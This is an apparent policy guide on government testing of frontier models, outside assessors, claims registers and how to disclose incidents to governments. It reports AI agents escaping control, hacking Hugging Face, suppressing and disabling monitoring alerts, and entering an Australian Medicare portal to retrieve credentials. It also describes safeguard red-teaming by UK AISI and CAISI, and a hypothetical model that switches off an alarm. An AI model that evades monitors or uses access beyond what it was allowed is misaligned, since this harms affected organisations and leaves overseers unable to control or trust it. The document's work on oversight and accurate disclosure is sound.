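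The company's duties after testers report a problem are probably the easiest term to leave out of an agreement, and the press release on the first American agreements did not mention them. A useful clause would specify how soon the company must respond to a report, who will check the fix, and what happens if the release date arrives before this is done.

### How CAISI and UK AISI test

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both run tests by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with both. OpenAI had an interest in presenting this work as a success, but its account includes practical details that official announcements usually lack.

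UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Testing continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers its internal rules on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. For some tests, OpenAI switched off particular protections so that the institute could examine the others separately.

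OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and OpenAI's technical teams took part directly. UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content.

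According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. UK AISI's testers could still find general ways around them, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

Policy staff need to pass on the conditions of such a test along with its result. The testers had information that attackers lack, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A minister will overestimate the danger if told only that UK AISI got past the safeguards, and may not realise how much the safeguards depend on the bans if told only that they are stronger.

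CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff learn how the product worked, and later tested the released version. They found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. After further analysis, its staff built a demonstration attack that got past those protections about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

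If CAISI had only had time for its first analysis, it would have told OpenAI that the flaws were useless to attackers. It also found the flaws when people were already using the product, which is an argument for giving testers equally deep access before release.

In 2026, UK AISI found a general way round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw, but UK AISI could not confirm this to its own government because it could not properly test that version.

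A company can avoid this by reserving time for a second test. In a 20-day testing period, for example, the institute could report by day 12, the engineers could finish repairs by day 16, and the institute could repeat the attacks that had worked in the last four days. The head of evaluations should propose those dates, because she knows how long repairs usually take. The policy lead shouldn't describe a repair as government-tested until the institute has confirmed it.

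### The unpublished framework of August 2026

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

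According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The 30 days in the final version count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If those partners get the model two weeks before everyone else, the government's access can begin 44 days before launch. A policy lead who asks engineers to have the model ready "a month before release" could get it to the government two weeks late.

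The administration finished the framework by its deadline but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with selected companies at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, described its contents, citing people who knew about the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30 days, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. Various officials would review the model, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public version.

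Technical staff would bear most of the burden of these terms. Testing a nearly finished version gives officials more relevant results but leaves engineers less time to fix any problems. The limits on employees' access could exclude the engineers who would make those fixes. The company's evaluators may not know the pass mark, because the cyber test is classified and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". A company that joins the scheme would be prudent to have at least one evaluator with a security clearance.

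Companies had sent back edits to a draft, but officials didn't let them scan or photograph the text at the August meeting, so the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Sources said the framework still didn't specify how to approach the government, who would review the models or which models it covered. One said the government in effect expected companies to know when they were making a new frontier model.

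The author recommends sending both a policy lead and an evaluator to such a meeting. Each should write down the terms separately that day, and the company should then send officials a letter stating its understanding of the dates, storage rules and limits on staff access. Officials may not reply, but the engineers will at least be working from a text the government has had a chance to correct.

Companies that officials didn't invite were in a worse position. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that they could face a complicated choice about whether to join. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fears that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start in the AI race. The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but the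 reason for hiding whom a developer should contact is less clear.

### The dispute over British access

The June order puts the US government ahead of trusted partners but does not specify whether those partners can include foreign governments. Axios found in August that this was still unclear, and by September the uncertainty was affecting Britain.

Late that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems and review the models before its partners received them. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg,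 in a report carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, while Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

In the case mentioned earlier, Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that it still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

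It is unclear why the two companies acted differently. The US government may have tested Astra first, which would have left OpenAI free to share it, or OpenAI may have shared it before the request arrived. Anthropic appeared to be following the request, but the explanation Mint quoted did not mention the government. Anthropic was also in conflict with the administration over other matters, so it may have felt less able to refuse.

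The administration had restricted Anthropic more severely earlier in the year, when it "blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national", according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Taken literally, the block would have covered British government testers. Bloomberg did not give its date, legal basis or any exceptions, so it is unclear whether it still applied to Mythos 5.1 in September.

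The difference between a legal block and a request matters to the company's policy and legal staff. If the law forbids access, the policy lead can tell the British government so and end the discussion. A request for a delay leaves the company with a choice that it may have to defend to both governments, though a company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon may treat the request almost as an order.

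Testing in sequence also takes longer. Suppose a model is ready on 1 September, the US government takes its full 30 days, and UK AISI needs 16. If they test at the same time, both finish by 1 October, though the company's engineers have to support two teams at once. If UK AISI has to wait for the US government to finish, it finishes on 17 October. The company must then delay the release by 16 days, persuade UK AISI to do less, or release the model before UK AISI's results arrive.

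The request became public while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations proposing a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety. His officials played down the request's effect. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, again allowing developers to give UK AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), did not mention whether Anthropic would now share Mythos 5.1.

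A company that promises to let a government test a model before release should plan for another government to object. One suggested clause would require the company to tell the first government's testing institute within two working days of any request to delay access, unless the law forbids disclosure. The institute could then reassign its testers, and its director wouldn't have to explain an unexpected gap in testing to parliament.

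### When testers report to the White House

In June 2026 national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI, America's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this in a story the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told CAISI to remove its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models privately.

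In October The Information reported that the three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, according to CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. On 8 November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

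Political officials can influence a test without changing its result, for example by choosing what it measures. The classified test in the June order measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the NSA's designation. Officials can also decide which country tests first, who runs the testing centre and whether anyone outside government reads its findings. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading CAISI. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company.

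Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. None of these reports includes an allegation that anyone has changed a score. A likelier danger is that staff avoid a test they expect their superiors to dislike, which would leave no altered document as evidence.

Being close to the White House also has advantages. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has no permanent director. Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. A White House sponsor might also get its staff faster access to classified information and more computing power. If people in power ignore an independent centre, even its excellent reports may not change any decisions.

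This argument is convincing about influence, but its claim about money is so far unproven. The Associated Press still reported a budget of $10 million in November, five months after the order to stop publishing. Budgets take time to change, so that figure isn't conclusive. But the administration could give the centre more resources without controlling what it publishes, for example by letting its technical staff release everything except secret or dangerous details.

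Companies have interests in this dispute too. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, praised the centre's testing. OpenAI may sincerely want capable testers and also prefer a familiar civilian office over a security agency that might slow its releases.

A company can't decide whom government testers report to, but it can keep its own technical and policy channels separate. The author recommends that the head of evaluations send test results to a named technical contact at the centre, with a copy to the policy lead. If a White House official asks the policy lead to drop or reorder a test, she should record the request and ask the technical contact to confirm it in writing. This takes a day at most and lets the company show later whether a test changed for a technical or a political reason.

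### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to the Accord's requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI and each assessor first agree on a scope, but the extracts quoted by thezvi show that the four agreements differ considerably.

| Assessor | Who sets the question | Access | Main audience | What the assessor will publish |
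|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Apollo, within models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI and the public | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | METR, within one large training run | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records | Not specified | Terms not clear |
| Transluce | OpenAI and Transluce, on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and staff | Not specified | Nothing about internal-only models |
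| Goodfire | OpenAI and Goodfire, on monitoring and correcting training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers | Lessons as the work proceeds |

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. It has unusual freedom within this narrow subject. METR can decide what to investigate and how to test the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). But OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and the two had not yet agreed on the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

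Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether strong tests provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, which matters because an engineer who distrusts a monitoring system may know more about its faults than the manager responsible for it.

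Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks. It plans another of about eight weeks in early 2027, when it will also examine how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. thezvi compared its role to contract work and cited a report by The Information that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor that helps engineers improve a model will find it harder to judge that model impartially.

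Assessors' right to publish has varied as much as their access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

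Apollo has better terms. It can publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. But it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted more editorial independence before, in a review of their internal AI use, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The author recommends that security staff and lawyers decide on redactions, and that communications staff see the report in advance but correct only factual errors. Communications staff are employed partly to protect the company's reputation, so a favourable report is less credible if they approve it.

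Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an assessment isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their buildings could take secrets to rivals, and an assessor with every employee's access would be a valuable target for spies. These security risks justify supervised devices and restrictions on removing data, but they don't explain why OpenAI should choose which engineers the assessors meet.

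In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later described watching auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access and scope. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer", according to the account thezvi quotes. OpenAI had recently fired Balesni and two colleagues, reportedly over how they shared information with outsiders, so this is one side of a dispute. But the published terms support the central point, because they give assessors selected records and staff for a few weeks or months, which is much less than an employee has. OpenAI calls this a first phase and could widen the access.

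## Making accurate statements to governments

The person who reports test results to officials usually works from a summary, which may itself be based on an earlier summary. Each writer shortens the text for a busier reader, so a careful finding can become a blanket assurance without anyone lying.

### How a finding loses its limits

In a hypothetical example, a company's security engineers imitate a model trying to break out of its test network to see whether the barriers hold and the alarms go off.

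| Stage | Sentence | What the writer dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | "In August 2026 Model B's pre-release test network stopped 194 of 200 staged escapes and monitoring flagged 180 attempts, but we did not test the training network." | Nothing yet |
| Summary for executives | "Model B's pre-release test network stopped 97% of staged escapes, and monitoring flagged 90% of attempts." | The date, the number of attempts and the untested training network |
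| Briefing for officials | "Before release, we tested Model B on an isolated network, where monitoring flags attempts to escape." | The six escapes and the 20 attempts that monitoring missed |
| Testimony | "Before release, we test our most capable models on isolated, monitored networks." | The limit to one model and one network |
| Press statement | "Our models are tested in isolated, monitored environments." | The limit to the most capable models before release, so the claim seems to cover models in training too |

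Each sentence shortens the one before it in an acceptable way. A press officer who compares the last sentence with the testimony will find only a small change, but comparing it with the test report will show her that a result for one network has become a claim about all the company's models. Whoever approves the final wording should therefore read the original report.

The report also omits how many of the six successful escapes monitoring missed, which officials would need to know. The figures of 97% and 90% are consistent with any number from none to six. If monitoring caught all six, it made up for the weak barrier. If it missed all six, both protections failed together, which is plausible because a trick that gets a model out may also hide it from monitoring.

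### A question to Amazon

Sometimes the person who has to answer a question about a commitment has no finding to base the answer on. In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked companies what they had done to keep the 2023 White House commitments, and it later published their replies. It sent its question to Amazon's general press mailbox on 18 December and asked for an answer by 16 January.

A week after that deadline, a senior manager for policy communications, covering for a colleague on leave, apologised that "we are still waiting on information" because several people were away. Schrantz sent Amazon's answer on 28 January, 41 days after the question (*Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th*, 2025).

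The emails show that a communications office received a question about safety work and could not answer it alone. They don't show whose information the manager was waiting for, and Amazon might have answered a government faster.

The Brennan Center had asked for an answer on each numbered commitment, but Amazon sent four general paragraphs. Amazon had promised to protect its own model weights, but on security it described how customers could encrypt their data and did not mention how it protected the weights. It reported "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" but gave no results. Nothing in the answer looks false, but an official could have checked very little of it.

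Google's reply, in the same correspondence, addressed the White House commitments one by one, which made gaps in the reply easier to find. As evidence that it shared information with governments, Google cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, but signing them was another promise and didn't show that it had shared any. Google also wrote that it stored its models on infrastructure where "we can apply" its security framework, which left unclear whether it did apply the framework.

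### Keeping a claims register

A claims register is a record of each safety statement a company has made to a government, with its evidence, scope, owner and review date. With one, Amazon's communications manager might have been able to send most of an answer on the day she received the question. The author recommends that each entry contain:

- the exact wording, including its tense, because "we tested" describes an event and "we test" describes a continuing practice;
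- the evidence, meaning the original report or log;
- the models covered, by name and version;
- the known exceptions;
- the technical owner of the system described;
- the date and result of legal review;
- an expiry date, after which nobody may repeat the statement without a new check.

The policy lead also records who received the statement and when.

Before a statement goes out, the technical owner compares it with the evidence and considers whether the evidence would surprise an official who had read only the statement. The owner then asks an engineer who uses the system every day whether the statement has any exceptions, because managers often don't know about the shortcuts people take. The lawyer checks the wording against the law and against what the company has told other governments. If anyone edits the text after that, the technical owner reviews it again.

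Under the division of decisions proposed earlier, the head of evaluations must agree to technical wording, but she can let the head of security do this for claims about networks.

A witness can't wait for these checks during a hearing, so she should bring the approved entries and offer a written answer to any question they don't cover. The policy lead can read the transcript the next day and correct mistakes while the committee still remembers the question.

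### One claim becomes two

Suppose the policy lead wants to tell a ministry that "our models are tested in isolated, monitored environments." The head of security, as technical owner, asks what each part means.

An official who is told that a company's systems are "tested", "isolated" or "monitored" will probably assume the strongest meaning of each word. "Tested" could cover only the formal evaluations before release, or also the tasks that a model attempts during reinforcement learning. "Isolated" could mean that the network has no internet connection, or that it has a filtered one. "Monitored" could mean that the company keeps logs, that software raises alarms, or that a person is watching around the clock.

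The phrase "our models" causes the most trouble, because different protections apply to a model before and after release. A released model often works on the open internet, so the public depends on its safeguards, such as its refusal to attack a stranger's computer. A model in training may not have those safeguards yet, or engineers may have removed them for a test, so the public depends on the network that confines it. If the company describes both kinds of model in one sentence, officials may assume that every model has both protections.

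The head of security checks the August logs and finds that monitoring missed four of the six escapes. She and the policy lead then write two entries.

**Author's example: two entries in a claims register**

| Field | Released model | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Before releasing Model B, we tested it on a network cut off from the internet. In August 2026 that network stopped 194 of 200 staged escapes. Monitoring missed four of the six that succeeded." | "Model C, which is still in training, can download software through a filtered connection. Software checks its actions at all hours, and staff review alerts on weekdays. We have not yet tested the filter." |
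| Evidence | August test report and logs | Network settings and staff rota on 6 November |
| Models covered | Model B, final version | All versions of Model C since 5 October |
| Known exceptions | Two outside assessors tested Model B on their own computers | Some staff use an early version of Model C outside the training network |
| Technical owner | Head of security | Head of security |
| Legal review | Approved 9 November | Approved 10 November for confidential briefings |
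| Expiry | 9 February 2027, or when the network changes | 10 December 2026, or after any escape or monitoring failure |

These entries are less reassuring than the original sentence, but the ministry now knows that nobody has tested the filter around Model C, and it can ask when the company will.

On 20 November an engineer discovers that Model C has switched off one of its alarms. The head of security suspends the second entry that afternoon. The register lists three officials who received the statement, so the policy lead writes to all three the next morning. Without the list she would have to search old emails, and might miss the official whom a colleague briefed by phone.

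### The rules on statements and model reports

SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are carrying out or complying with their safety frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading its developer's control, so a claim about isolated test networks could well fall under the ban.

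The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A press officer who honestly believed the last line of the invented chain would meet the good-faith condition, but whether her statement was reasonable would probably depend on how the company had checked it. A register could help the company's defence, or damage it if the technical owner had recorded an exception that the policy lead ignored.

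The EU Code makes it harder for a company to send officials only a summary. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory prepares a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. It also describes the versions of the model and how their protections differ.

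The company also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can read some of what the model did and form their own view. Random selection prevents the company from choosing only flattering samples.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It generally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The AI Act also allows fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" that a provider supplies intentionally or negligently. Policy staff should worry most about supplying incomplete information, since every sentence in the invented chain left something out.

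A company prepares the model report for a model that is going on the market, so an experimental model may spend months in training without one. SB 53 partly fills this gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Policy staff should check those summaries the same way they check testimony.

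### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face. On its cover page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a provision of the civil code on public nuisances, which are harms that affect a whole community or many people.

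SB 53 does not appear on that page. The choice of law matters to anyone who approves statements, because the Unfair Competition Law lacks SB 53's good-faith exception. Under that law, courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the speaker knew it was wrong.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

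Government testers ask companies to remove models' safeguards for tests, so doing this isn't suspicious in itself. The court has to decide whether OpenAI contained and monitored those models as well as it had claimed.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The opening paragraphs of the complaint do not name the policies, so the allegation is hard to assess. If the state can prove it, the company's policy staff may have described the written rules accurately without knowing that engineers weren't following them. A technical owner who checks whether engineers follow the rules could prevent that.

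Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI kept a claims register, it should have suspended any entry containing the word "monitored" when it discovered this.

OpenAI and California disagree about how much the company has told the state. Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company would provide information, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

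California alleges that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta's office also said that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the office multiple times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

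Both accounts could be true, because a company can hold several briefings and still withhold the documents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a decision to publish only the incidents that affected outsiders. But an official who relied on the public reports would have known of about a third of the total.

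Bonta soon repeated the figure of 80 without its qualifications, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a press statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A reader could easily take that to mean 80 attacks on other companies. IBTimes UK pointed out that OpenAI had reported 80 cases of lost control and that nobody had confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. A claims register could help governments too.

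OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Four days earlier, several non-profit groups had sued OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). OpenAI's reply is a better answer to the nuisance claim than to the claim about misleading statements, because if every company finds agents hard to contain, each has a reason to be more careful about promising containment.

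Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the combined penalty would be $400,000. If it counted 100,000 people who had seen a misleading statement, the combined penalty would be $500 million.

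The case may also produce better evidence about how OpenAI prepared its statements. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of documents before trial could give "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow added that a settlement could prevent this. No court has ruled on the allegations, and press coverage up to 22 November reported no further filing. Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter that day, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

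### Whether lawyers make disclosures less informative

Technical staff often worry that legal review will remove everything useful from a statement. A precise figure can turn out to be wrong or be used as evidence in court, so a cautious lawyer deletes it, and the official receives a statement like Amazon's four paragraphs. SB 53 may encourage such deletions, because a company can reduce its risk of making a false statement by saying no more than it must.

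But vague assurances carry legal risks too. "Our models are tested in isolated, monitored environments" becomes false as soon as one network leaks or one alarm fails, while a dated result such as "The network stopped 194 of 200 staged escapes in August" stays true even if the network fails later. California is challenging general assurances about strict control and constant oversight. For routine statements, a good lawyer should therefore prefer the specific statement, even though it is longer and less impressive.

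The worry is more justified once a company expects to be sued. The figure of six escapes is not misleading, but the state could use it to argue that the company knew its network leaked. OpenAI's lawyers have reason to release as little as the law allows while the case continues. A register could also become evidence. According to Myrow, fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, so a company should assume that its opponents may read whatever it writes down.

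The register is still worth keeping, because the test reports and emails exist anyway and are harder to explain without it. Lawyers should be able to remove a detail that is wrong, legally protected or dangerous to publish. If they have another objection, they should propose wording that keeps the number and its exceptions. The technical owner then decides whether the edited statement would give officials a different impression of the evidence, and the company shouldn't send it if it would.

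In the invented case, the lawyer wants to cut the sentence about the four escapes that monitoring missed, because it might help an attacker. The head of security agrees to move it to a confidential annex for the ministry. The policy lead then suggests adding to the public version that the company monitors its test network. The head of security refuses, because the company can't take public credit for its monitoring while keeping the failures confidential.

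## Telling a government about an incident

A claims register suits statements that a company can check before making them. But when a model breaks into a government's computers, the company has to tell the government before it has finished investigating, because the government can't protect itself until it knows about the breach. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it discovered that one of its models had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

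The government's side of the case is unusually well documented because on 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age built a timeline from them. Evidence about OpenAI's side comes from the company's statements and from what Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October.

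### From the access to the prime minister's office

OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and gained access to parts of the portal that are closed to the public.

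**The Medicare incident, in Australian Eastern Standard Time**

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | OpenAI's model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
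| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency, and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's senior advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office tells the prime minister's office, and the AI Safety Institute finds out | 92 |
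| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

Some reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the gap between the access and the email at 84 days. That count runs from 18 June, the Californian date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates are Australian or both are Californian.

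The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, though the company may have known slightly earlier. OpenAI sent the email 29 days after that date. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* gives the date of discovery as 11 August, but the difference may be due to California's time zone.

### The company's delay and the government's

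For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. It found out only because it was reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Better monitoring, rather than a better notification procedure, could have shortened that period. OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days, when it knew about the incident and the government didn't.

It then took the government nine days to get the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Gallagher admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day, and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI shares the blame for those 36 hours because it chose that inbox.

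The government itself was responsible for most of the other seven and a half days. Services Australia spent four of them, including a weekend, confirming the weakness, and rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating probably explains why its security chief, Garrett McDonald, planned to raise the matter with Gallagher's office at a regular catch-up. Nobody had told the AI Safety Institute by 19 September. That day, someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute and warned that "we will get asked when they were advised".

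The government also failed to pass on some of the facts accurately. OpenAI's email said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings. A briefing for the minister on 18 September said there was no evidence that "credentials or data were accessed". The claim about data contradicted the email.

OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The company had identified all of this activity by mid-August, about six weeks before it told the institute.

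### Kwon's explanation

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to "understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the affected agencies, Information Age reported. In September the company had also attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

This is a fair reason to wait a day or two. Early findings are often wrong, and a company that tells a foreign government about a break-in that never happened will waste that government's time and lose credibility. The event was also new to OpenAI, which had no established practice to follow.

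It is a poor reason for waiting 29 days, because the extra time didn't produce an accurate notice. In the email, OpenAI reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". In its 28 September apology, much of which IT-Online reproduced, it admitted that the model had retrieved credentials. It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the mistake, but the minister's briefing had already repeated it.

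OpenAI also lacked some of the facts it was waiting for, because they were in Services Australia's server logs. The agency's staff used those logs to check whether the model had done anything that the email left out, and they could have started a month earlier. In the meantime, the weakness remained open to anyone else who found it. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

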